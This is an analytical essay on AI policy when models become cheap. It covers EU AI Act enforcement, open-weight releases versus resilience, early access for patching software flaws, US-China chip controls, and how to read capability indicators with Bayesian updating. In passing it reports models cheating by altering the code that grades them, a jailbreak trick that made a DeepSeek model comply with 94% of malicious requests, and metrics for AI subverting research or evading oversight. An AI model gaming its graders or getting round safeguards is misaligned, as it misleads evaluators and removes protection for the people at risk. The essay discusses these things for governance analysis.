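European law has more ways to deal with cheap models. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of models above it, acting on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists. It can also change the threshold, and the European Commission's *Recital 111* calls for adjusting it as algorithms improve and for testing capabilities. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that developers above the threshold can argue that their model is harmless.

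Lowering the compute threshold would not work for long on its own. To keep up with a threefold yearly gain in efficiency, the Commission would have to cut the threshold by two-thirds every year, and it would soon be regulating small laboratories whose models do nothing dangerous. Testing what models can do would be more accurate, but it requires staff. The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 people in July 2026, which might be enough to test models from a few leading developers but not hundreds of modified open models.

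On 29 August, the European Commission sent its first binding requests for information under the EU AI Act, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some were about safety, and others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Chinese companies also received requests. The Commission can fine developers that break the rules and restrict access to their models, as Stan reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Restricting access works well for a model that runs only on its developer's servers, but not for downloaded copies of an open-weight model.

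In a commodity market, governments would therefore need rules for the organisations that use AI, whichever model they choose. A hospital might have to test an agent before giving it access to patient records, and a bank might have to limit the payments an agent can make without approval. Such rules would cover a modified copy of an old model as well as Anthropic's newest product. They would not stop criminals, who would ignore them.

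### Limiting access or preparing for misuse

Narayanan and Kapoor oppose trying to keep powerful AI in a few hands. They think such limits would be hard to enforce, because knowledge spreads and the cost of training a given capability keeps falling. They also think limits would give great power to the few companies and governments that kept access, and would create single points of failure, since a flaw in one widely used model could affect everyone who depends on it.

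They prefer *resilience*, which means making society better at preventing, absorbing and recovering from harm. Filtering out fake emails that steal passwords is one example. When someone asks a model for a persuasive email, the model has no way to determine whether it is for marketing or fraud. An email filter can use more information, such as the sender's address and the links in the message, and it works whichever model the criminal used.

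Europe experienced the risk of depending on American AI in June 2026, when the American government put export controls on Anthropic's frontier models and Fable 5 briefly went offline worldwide. The government later withdrew the controls. Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要”：中国大模型将如何选择？* (2026) describes the controls as the main reason European companies were turning to Chinese open-weight models, ahead of the models' low cost. Open-weight models avoid the danger of a sudden loss of access. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, warned that being able to switch off access overnight would hurt the AI companies as well as their customers.

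The resilience argument is weakest for biological weapons. Society can absorb some attacks from most kinds of misuse while it improves its defences, but one engineered epidemic could kill millions of people before a vaccine was ready. The risk that someone will try also grows with the number of users. Suppose one person in 100,000 would use AI to start an epidemic if it gave them the ability. The chance that at least one user would try is about 10% with 10,000 users, and an attempt is almost certain with a million.

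Developers can train a closed model to refuse dangerous requests, monitor its users and ban those who keep trying. Anyone who downloads an open model can remove its refusals. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on competition with China, cites an American government test of how models respond to openly malicious requests. When testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of the requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, and the test did not measure whether the answers would have helped anyone build a weapon.

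Resilience can still help a lot, because an attacker needs more than instructions. Companies that make synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences, and laboratories can check who uses their equipment. But if a future model could guide an untrained person past those obstacles, it would be reckless to publish its weights before the defences were ready.

The two sides can agree on more than it seems. Narayanan and Kapoor's objections are strongest against limits on general-purpose AI, where millions of legitimate users would lose a useful tool. A limit on detailed help with pathogens would affect few of them. Developers can build such a limit into an open model, at least partly, by leaving the most dangerous material out of its training data, so that someone who removes the model's refusals gains less. This protects people only if every developer of capable models does it.

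### The months before a capability becomes cheap

If a dangerous capability will spread anyway, governments can use the delay to prepare for it. Anthropic took a similar approach in April 2026, when it gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview, a model that is good at finding and combining software flaws, so that they could repair their software before attackers had a comparable model. According to Anthropic, the developers of the Firefox browser then fixed almost 20 times as many security bugs in one month as their monthly average for 2025.

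A few months' delay before attackers get a new model can matter a great deal. Suppose a program has 1,200 flaws that the model can find, and attackers get an equally good one four months after the developers do. If the developers keep fixing their usual ten flaws a month, 1,160 remain when the attackers catch up. If they use the new model to fix 200 a month, 400 remain. Another two months would let them fix the rest, and any delay beyond that would give no further protection against that model.

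The number of fixes does not show how much safer Firefox became, since some of the bugs may have been minor or hard to exploit. In ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, describes Mythos as a wake-up call but says Firefox's maker, Mozilla, already had relatively well-protected systems. He is not convinced that AI will help attackers more than defenders.

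Firefox is also an easy case, because it has expert developers and most copies update themselves. A water company may run control software whose maker went out of business years ago. Publishing a fix can even make users who don't install it less safe, since attackers can study the fix to find the flaw and then look for machines that still have it. Open-weight models have recently trailed closed ones at breaking into computers by about four to seven months, which is enough time to patch a browser but not to replace the equipment at every water company.

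Early access also has to reach the right people. The first Mythos release left out organisations outside the United States, so although foreign users of Firefox received the fixes, no one used the model to check software that, for example, a Portuguese hospital had written for itself.

A single leading developer can give defenders six months to prepare by delaying its release. If five developers reach the same capability within weeks, the preparation time ends as soon as one of them releases its model to everybody. They would have to agree on a delay, or governments would have to require one for specific capabilities, such as finding serious flaws in widely used software. Delaying all new models would cost the economy much more and add little protection.

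If AI progress stalled, preparation would be easier because defenders could work through the flaws that the last generation of models had exposed before another generation arrived. If progress continued at a human pace, each new model would find flaws that the previous one had missed, so early access would have to become routine. If AI accelerated its own progress, the same four months could bring several times as many new flaws, and people might not be able to install the fixes in time.

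### What a lead over China is worth

Anthropic's paper describes two possible worlds in 2028. In one, the United States has closed the gaps in its export controls on chips, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones. In the other, the gaps remain, and Chinese models trail by only a few months. They are slightly worse but cheap, customers can run them on their own premises, and much of the world uses them. The second world looks a lot like a commodity market, which Anthropic would have commercial reasons to dislike as well.

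In May 2026 Anthropic estimated that the United States led China in AI by at least several months. It argues that Chinese companies have stayed that close by smuggling chips, renting American chips in other countries and training on the answers of American models. It wants the US government to stop all three. An analysis it cites forecasts that Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

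The value of such a lead depends on how the pace of progress changes. Suppose the leader gains 12 points of capability in the first year, and a follower takes the same path six months later. The table shows how far ahead the leader is at the end of each year.

| Path of progress | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stall after year 1 | 6 points | 0 | 0 |
| Steady progress | 6 points | 6 points | 6 points |
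| Pace doubles every year | 6 points | 12 points | 24 points |

The lead keeps growing only if progress accelerates, even though the follower is never more than six months behind. Anthropic expects something like the last row, because it thinks a lead in computing power will produce better algorithms and AI that does research will strengthen the effect. The paper's case for urgency depends heavily on this expectation. But the lead would grow more slowly if Chinese laboratories could use American models in their own research, which Anthropic says they already do.

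ChinAI also disputes the assumption that countries will put new capabilities to use almost at once. Anthropic says a regime could deploy a new military capability "in weeks, not years". Ding studied more than ten earlier technologies and found that they took much longer to spread. Electricity changed armies over decades, mostly through communications, transport and supplies rather than through spectacular weapons. If an army needs ten years to reorganise around AI, a rival whose models are six months behind can overtake it by reorganising slightly faster. Ding doubts that China would reorganise faster than the United States, because the share of Chinese businesses that use cloud computing is only half the American share.

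Export controls look worse if AI takes more than ten years to change the balance of power. They give China a reason to build its own chip industry and to find suppliers that Washington can't control, and it may have done both by then. Anthropic answers that China was already spending heavily on chips before the controls and still can't make enough advanced ones. That is a good reply for the next few years, but it doesn't show that China will still be short of advanced chips in the 2030s.

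Anthropic and Ding also disagree about safety. Anthropic argues that companies in a close race will skip precautions. Ding cites theoretical work in which extra competitors sometimes make a race safer, and he warns that tighter controls would make it harder to cooperate with China on safety. His argument is weaker because he says little about what would happen if AI did start to drive its own progress. His main evidence on that point is an OpenAI experiment in which three engineers had AI write all the code for a product and, for a time, spent every Friday cleaning up the results, but later models may need less cleanup.

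Chip controls would have some effect even if Chinese and American models were equally good, because running models takes chips, as training them does. A country with few chips can serve fewer users and run fewer agents. In a commodity market, the main effect of the controls might be to limit how much China can use its models.

Controls on models, however, could make it harder to promote American AI abroad, which Anthropic wants the government to do. Foreign customers will hesitate to rely on American AI if Washington might cut them off, and the Fable 5 episode has made that a real concern.

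### Policies for all the scenarios and for only one

Governments don't know which path AI will take, so they should prioritize policies that help on every path. The table gives a rough judgement of how much each policy would help.

| Policy | Stall | Human-paced progress | Self-sustaining acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing and replacing weak software | High | High | High, but it may be too slow |
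| Screening orders for synthetic DNA | High | High | High |
| Incident reports for all capable models | High | High | High |
| Government experts who can test models | Medium | High | High |
| Chip controls meant to secure a long lead | Low | Medium | High |
| Reports on AI use inside laboratories | Low | Medium | High |
| A pause that countries can verify | Low | Low to medium | High |
| A ban on releasing new open-weight models | Low | Medium | Uncertain |

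Repairing software is worthwhile even if AI never improves again, because existing models can already find flaws. DNA screening would also catch attackers who don't use AI. Neither measure requires knowing which model somebody used or how much computing went into it. Both still cost money, and a small hospital won't replace a working machine just because a new one would be harder to attack. Governments may have to pay for some of the work.

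*Incident reporting* is cheap, but current laws apply it too narrowly for a world of cheap models. Illinois only encourages reports about models below its compute threshold. It could instead require reports of all sufficiently serious incidents, whichever model caused them. For open-weight models, the duty would have to fall on the organisation running the model, because the developer may never hear of the incident.

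Reports from inside laboratories matter most if progress begins to accelerate, because a company might then use its best model for research long before selling it. New York and Illinois will require large developers to summarise the catastrophic risks of internal use, normally every three months. European law may also cover models that a company never releases, as Andrš argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (2026). These rules suit a world with a few dominant developers better than one with many cheap models, but keeping them would be little burden if no company gains a large lead.

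A *ban on new open-weight models* is much harder to justify as a precaution. In a stall it would come too late, because people would already have copies of models nearly as good as the best. Under human-paced progress it could delay dangerous capabilities, but it would also deprive defenders, researchers and poorer countries of cheap tools and strengthen the remaining sellers. In an acceleration it might do little, if the leading developers were already withholding their best models. A rule against releasing models that fail a specific test, such as one for whether they help users work with dangerous pathogens, would have most of the benefit with much smaller drawbacks.

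A *verified pause* would require large sacrifices and is worthwhile mainly if progress is about to run out of control. Working out how to verify one would demand much less. Inspectors would need to know where the large clusters of chips are and be able to tell a training run from ordinary inference, and rival governments would have to trust the method. Developing the method could take years, so a government that waited for clear proof of acceleration would probably start too late.

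## Indicators that tell the scenarios apart

A new figure helps to tell two scenarios apart only if it is more likely under one than under the other. The share of firms that use AI will probably rise next year whether progress stalls or accelerates, so a rise is weak evidence for either. Falling prices can be weak evidence too. Suppose prices have a 95% chance of falling in a commodity market and a 90% chance in a concentrated one. Someone who initially thought the two markets equally likely should raise the probability of a commodity market only to about 51% after seeing prices fall.

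### How far one figure should move us

Suppose we start the year by giving a stall a 20% chance, human-paced progress 60% and self-sustaining acceleration 20%. During the year, the leading scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) grow at the same rate as before. Steady growth would be unusual in a stall, normal under human-paced progress and possible early in an acceleration, so we give it likelihoods of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.3. We apply Bayes' rule by multiplying each starting probability by its likelihood, then dividing each product by the sum of the three so that the results add up to 100%.

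| Scenario | Starting probability | Likelihood of steady growth | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stall | 20% | 0.1 | 0.02 | 4% |
| Human-paced progress | 60% | 0.7 | 0.42 | 84% |
| Self-sustaining acceleration | 20% | 0.3 | 0.06 | 12% |

These inputs are only illustrative, and the answer depends heavily on them. Suppose a stall would come from a chip shortage that begins in three years. Steady growth this year would then be as likely under a stall as under human-paced progress. Raising its likelihood under a stall from 0.1 to 0.7 gives probabilities of 23% for a stall, 68% for human-paced progress and 10% for acceleration, so a steady year barely changes the probability of a stall. People who expect a stall therefore need to say when it would start.

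Once we know the other measure, METR's time horizons should change our estimate much less, because the two cover many of the same models, mostly on tasks that a computer can mark. If the time horizons also keep to their trend and we treat that as separate evidence with the same likelihoods, the chance of a stall drops from 4% to 0.6%. That drop is too large because it counts some of the same evidence twice.

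### Figures for the loop and the economy

The cut-offs in this table are rough judgements. They are based on training compute continuing to grow four- to fivefold a year, because a change in that rate could speed up or slow down progress even if the feedback loop stayed the same.

| Indicator and publisher | Latest figure | Favours a stall | Favours human-paced progress | Favours acceleration | How it misleads |
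|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research speed, allowing for compute (METR, Anthropic only) | About twice the earlier pace | Returns to the earlier pace | Levels off near double | Keeps rising | Covers well-defined tasks at one company |
| Algorithmic efficiency (estimates in Cunningham and colleagues) | Threefold a year in pretraining, perhaps tenfold overall | Under twofold | Steady | Rises each year without more researchers | Data since 2024 are poor |
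| ECI slope (Epoch AI) | 14 to 15 points a year | Under 5 | 10 to 20 | Over 25 and rising | Leaves out unreleased models |
| Time horizon (METR) | At least 16 hours, doubling about every four months | Doubling takes over a year | Doubling time stays steady | Each doubling comes sooner | Too few long tasks |
| American firms using AI (Census Bureau) | 22% | Rises | Rises | Rises | Counts trivial uses |
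| Productivity (survey by Yotzov and colleagues) | No effect at nine in ten firms | Small gains | Gains build up over years | Sudden gains, perhaps late | Misses savings that firms pass on |
| Investment (four biggest spenders) | $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026 | Falls | Grows with AI revenue | Grows ever faster, with revenue to match | Follows investors' hopes |

The first row comes closest to measuring the self-improvement loop, but nobody publishes research speed with compute held fixed. METR measured the pace at Anthropic while compute kept growing, and checked that faster growth in compute did not explain the change. A loop too weak to sustain itself could still produce a single doubling of the pace, so the next few measurements matter more than the first. Successive measurements of two, three and five times the old pace would be strong evidence of acceleration. Burtsev likewise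 argues that diagnosing the loop requires estimates from successive development cycles, because a steep benchmark curve could have other causes.

The ECI has a longer record. GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, OpenAI's o1 scored 142.3 in December 2024 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra*. The frontier score thus rose by about 9 points a year over the first 21 months and about 14 points a year over the next 21. Epoch's trend lines show a rise of 14 to 15 points a year since 2024.

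That record shows progress speeding up once and then continuing at a fairly steady pace. A new training method may explain the speedup. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds acceleration on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and reward the correct ones in training. Progress did not accelerate in the same way on WeirdML V2, a test that models take without external tools, though Epoch had only about a year of earlier data for comparison.

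The public record may also miss the start of an acceleration. thezvi notes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. The unreleased models make that argument hard to defend. If companies hold back their best models for longer, the public ECI could flatten while progress inside them speeds up.

### When models outgrow the tests

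In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra forecast that the longest METR time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 60% chance of it being between 15 and 40 hours. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called the forecast much too conservative. The best model at the time of her forecast had a horizon of about five hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 had since reached about 12.

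But the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few tasks that long, and it had often estimated how long they would take a person instead of timing one. When a model passes nearly every task, one more success or failure can change its estimated horizon greatly. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos Preview then reached "at least" 16 hours, which METR called the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks. METR could not have used its existing tasks to tell whether Cotra's median was right.

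Longer tests are expensive. Having two people each attempt 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of work, and *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that paying specialists to do this would easily cost more than $1 million. METR added longer tasks in November 2026, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure.

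METR's estimates of how long tasks take people are also uncertain. METR averages only the successful attempts. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that including the failures raises models' horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a horizon of 16 hours might really be 7 or 37. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is more reliable than any single horizon, unless METR's testers were more skilled on the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler had no data to check.

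A steady doubling time doesn't prove that ability improves at a steady rate. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Among tasks that take humans between two and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for AI, but above 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily with length. Extending the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. If Fithian is right, each doubling since models passed 30 minutes represents a larger gain in ability than a doubling before that.

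In *General capability*, Gregory Lewis (2026) argues that no AI score has units of equal size, as the Celsius scale does, so we can't simply read off whether progress is speeding up. Burtsev's model suggests a partial remedy, tracking the cost of completing a fixed set of tasks to a fixed standard. A fall from $100 to $25 means the same thing wherever it happens. But this method gives no figure for a task that earlier models couldn't do at any price.

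Models can also cheat, for example by changing the code that marks their work. In June 2026 METR got three different time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored the cheating, and did not consider the results robust. To see why the scoring matters so much, suppose a model makes 100 attempts at 16-hour tasks, succeeds without cheating in 40, cheats in 30 and fails in 30.

| Treatment of cheating | Success rate | 50% time horizon |
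|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 40% | Under 16 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 57% | Over 16 hours |
| Count it as success | 70% | Well over 16 hours |

The strictest scoring suits an employer who wants to know what the model will reliably do. It may understate what the model can do, since the model might have succeeded honestly in some of the 30 cases where it cheated if cheating had been impossible. Publishing all three figures lets readers choose among them. However, a forecaster who switches scoring methods between models could make progress appear to accelerate when it hasn't, or hide a real acceleration.

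### From tests to real research

OpenAI has published figures on how often agents complete its own researchers' tasks, which are less tidy than benchmark tasks. In October 2026, agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded at monitoring a training run in 79% of cases, but at writing code for the systems that serve models to users in only 25%.

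The 50% horizon on this work was therefore at most about four hours, compared with at least 16 hours on METR's tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that forecasters who extrapolate from METR's chart greatly overestimate what AI can do in practice. He also finds that the 80% horizon inside OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than such forecasts imply.

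His point about the level is strong, but OpenAI's figures do not show slow growth at every success rate. Agents did better on the longer tasks in October (35%) than on the shorter ones in March (23%), so at that level of reliability the horizon more than doubled in seven months. An 80% success rate is harder to reach and matters more to a company that hopes to leave agents unsupervised. The mix of tasks may also have changed, since researchers probably hand over harder work as they come to trust the agents.

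OpenAI's spending data are less informative. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent computing a day in October, at list prices, up 62% in a month. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that more activity does not by itself show that science is moving faster.

A survey of the researchers is more useful. It asked what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of the team's headcount. If 60 people with agents do as much as 100 without, agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. (For another version of the question, the answer was 30% of the team's compute.) These are still opinions about a hypothetical trade, but 1.7 is much closer to METR's estimate for Anthropic as a whole than to the twelvefold gains that some Anthropic staff reported.

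METR's new tests include work that requires judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tests help show whether an acceleration would stay confined to work that computers can check. If METR's staff soon found half of the AI-designed evaluations useful, that would be better evidence of a broad acceleration than another ten ECI points.

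### Figures for the market

To tell the two kinds of market apart, we need figures that separate falling costs from falling margins.

| Indicator and publisher | Latest figure | Favours a commodity market | Favours a concentrated market | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price at fixed capability (Zhu) | Down about 40% a year to July 2026 | Closed models' prices fall faster than open ones' | Prices fall no faster than running costs | Efficiency lowers prices even without competition |
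| Open-weight lag (Epoch AI) | About four months in May 2026 | Shrinks, or buyers stop caring | Grows to a year or more | Four months is a bigger gap when progress is faster |
| Margins (Anthropic's listing documents) | About $1.72 of revenue per dollar of computing | Falls towards the cost of inference | Stays high when rivals match the model | Mixes training costs with running costs |
| Use of cheap models (Vercel) | Open-weight models had 36% of tokens and 8.6% of spending in July | Their share of spending on hard tasks rises | Their share of spending stays small | Covers customers who like to compare models |

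Margins are the most useful of the four indicators because they come closest to measuring pricing power. Anthropic could make its figure much more informative by reporting what it spends on computing for customers separately from what it spends on computing for training. If 30 cents of each dollar spent on computing went to serving customers, they would be paying almost six times the cost of that computing, but if 90 cents did, they would be paying less than twice the cost.

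Stronger evidence would come from a natural experiment in which a rival releases a model that matches the leader's on benchmarks at half the price. In a commodity market, the leader would have to cut its price or lose most of its customers within weeks. If neither happens, customers are not treating the models as interchangeable. Usage data by task would then show whether they stay because the leader's model is better at something the benchmarks miss or because switching is hard.

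### What laboratories could publish

Companies already hold much of the missing evidence about the self-improvement loop. Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for tracking how far AI has automated AI research and whether people can still oversee it.

| Kind of metric | What companies or outsiders would measure |
|---|---|
| Experiments | AI's performance on research tasks; AI alone against people alone and mixed teams; how often oversight catches an AI told to sabotage research; tests for misaligned behaviour; the yearly fall in compute needed for a given performance |
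| Surveys | Staff views on AI use and productivity; AI's part in high-stakes decisions |
| Daily operations | How researchers spend their time; defects in AI's output under different levels of review; attempts by AI to subvert research |
| Company data | The number of researchers and the spread of their performance; how compute divides between activities; compute's share of research spending; what AI may do without approval |

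Some of these indicators are easy to collect, because a company already knows how many researchers it employs and what it spends on chips. But time tracking raises privacy problems, and measuring defects requires a system for labelling AI's work and tracking it for months.

Most indicators are ambiguous on their own. Compute's share of spending could rise because AI is replacing researchers or because chips have become more expensive. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend reading the metrics together. If compute's share rose while more of the compute went to running AI researchers and staff spent less time writing code, automation would be the most likely explanation.

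Companies also have reasons to be selective about what they publish. A trial in which teams of people and AI easily beat AI working alone could undermine the marketing of agents, while the opposite result could alarm the public about jobs. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect the more sensitive figures in confidence and perhaps publish only industry totals. These figures could include how companies divide compute between activities and how often AI tries to subvert research.

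Cunningham and colleagues ask for data that would fill the gaps in their formula for the loop. They most want to know how fast algorithmic efficiency grows inside laboratories, how research spending divides between people, data, experiments and running AI researchers, and how many technical advances come from AI. The spending shares matter because they determine how fast total research effort is growing:

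growth of effort = sum of (each input's share of spending × its growth rate)

Growth rates here are natural logarithms. Suppose two laboratories both triple their algorithmic efficiency every year. In both, the number of people doubles, computing for experiments triples, and computing for AI researchers grows tenfold. They differ only in how they divide their money.

| | Laboratory A | Laboratory B |
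|---|---|---|
| Share spent on people | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Share spent on experiments | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Share spent on running AI researchers | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| Yearly growth of research effort | 3.2-fold | 4.8-fold |
| Strength of the loop (threshold: 1) | 0.31 | 0.68 |

The last row uses the higher estimate of what better AI researchers are worth. Laboratory B gets less improvement for each unit of effort, but its research gains much more from each advance in AI. An outsider who knew only the growth rates couldn't tell which laboratory was closer to the threshold.

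It is also unclear how far extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. The best test would be to randomly vary how much staff and compute research teams get, but that would be expensive. As a cheaper option, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If the answers were 10%, 20% and 100%, adding either one alone would help little, and large numbers of AI researchers would soon have to wait for chips. Answers of 40%, 40% and 96% would mean that extra researchers help considerably even with the same chips.

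In November, OpenAI published how its pretraining has improved and asked other developers to do the same, according to *AI #196*. It measured the improvement using *perplexity*, which is how badly a model predicts text, and proposed this measure as a way to monitor the pace of development. If companies tested their models on the same text and also published their training compute, outsiders could estimate algorithmic efficiency directly, although the measure would still miss gains from post-training.

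OpenAI also says the law should require AI laboratories to track and report signs of self-improvement. This would make it harder for laboratories to choose which results to report for publicity, but someone would still need to check the numbers. METR's agreement with Anthropic offers one way to do that. Anthropic could redact confidential information, but METR could disclose that it had done so and say whether its conclusions depended on the missing information. Readers then know how much they are taking on trust, although they can't judge the hidden evidence. METR says even its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to interpret much of the evidence.

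Companies would also have to decide in advance how to respond to the numbers. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that the companies now reporting on automation have not said at what level these metrics would lead them to limit it. Anthropic does have a threshold for the pace of progress, but the measure is vague enough that Anthropic and METR have argued over whether the company had crossed it.

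### What forecasters expect by 2028

Forecasts of "AGI", or artificial general intelligence, differ by decades, partly because forecasters mean different things by it.

| Forecaster | What has to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, a forecasting site (July 2026) | "Weakly general" AI: one system passes several tests, including conversation, school mathematics and a video game | August 2028 |
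| Metaculus (July 2026) | "General" AI: one system passes harder tests, including assembling a model car | October 2032 |
| Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute (spring 2026) | AI beats a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| Jack Clark (May 2026) | A frontier model trains its successor without people | 30% by the end of 2027, 60% by the end of 2028 |
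| Experts in a METR pilot study (August 2025) | Threefold acceleration in the growth of effective compute by 2029 | 20% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree that AGI existed before 2100. The institute's median date of 2050 assumes that this happens, so it implies roughly a 40% chance by 2050, and the median without that assumption is later. The institute's superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, gave 2047 on the same condition. The institute has also said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

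AI could reach any of the milestones in the first three forecasts at a human pace, so those forecasts don't test for the feedback loop. METR's pilot study comes closer to doing so. Cunningham and colleagues report that superforecasters gave only an 8% chance to a threefold acceleration in the growth of *effective compute*, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Fourteen months later, METR estimated that Anthropic was making about two years of progress in one year. That estimate used a different measure and covered a single company, but it makes 8% look low.

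The AI Futures Project, which expects faster change than most, put the doubling time of METR's horizons at 4 to 4.5 months in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. At a constant rate in that range, the horizon would grow from 16 hours in March 2026, though the true starting point may have been higher, to about 10 to 15 working weeks by the end of 2027 and a full working year in the second half of 2028. Naam says influential forecasts have AI doing tasks that take people years as early as 2027. That would require the doublings to keep getting faster, so METR's results for 2027 should help to distinguish a steady trend from an accelerating one, if its tests can measure horizons that long.

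*METR time horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicts the opposite. It estimates that horizons were growing about tenfold a year and forecasts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by reward) uses a sizeable share of developers' compute and they can no longer increase it so quickly. A slowdown in 2027 would support this explanation, but it would not by itself be a stall, because even the earlier pace was about threefold a year.

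Two more tests come in 2028. OpenAI hopes to have its automated AI researcher by March 2028, though it will partly be judging its own success. Clark's forecast will be easier to check if Anthropic and its rivals let outsiders see how much people contributed to a new model.

Suppose that at the end of 2028 our probabilities are those from the first example: 4% for a stall, 84% for human-paced progress and 12% for acceleration. We might put the chance that a model able to train its successor without people exists by then at 1% in a stall, 30% under human-paced progress and 80% in an acceleration. If no such model exists, the probability of acceleration falls from 12% to about 4%. If one does, it rises to 28%, but human-paced progress remains more likely at 72%. That would change only if progress kept speeding up over later models without extra people or chips.
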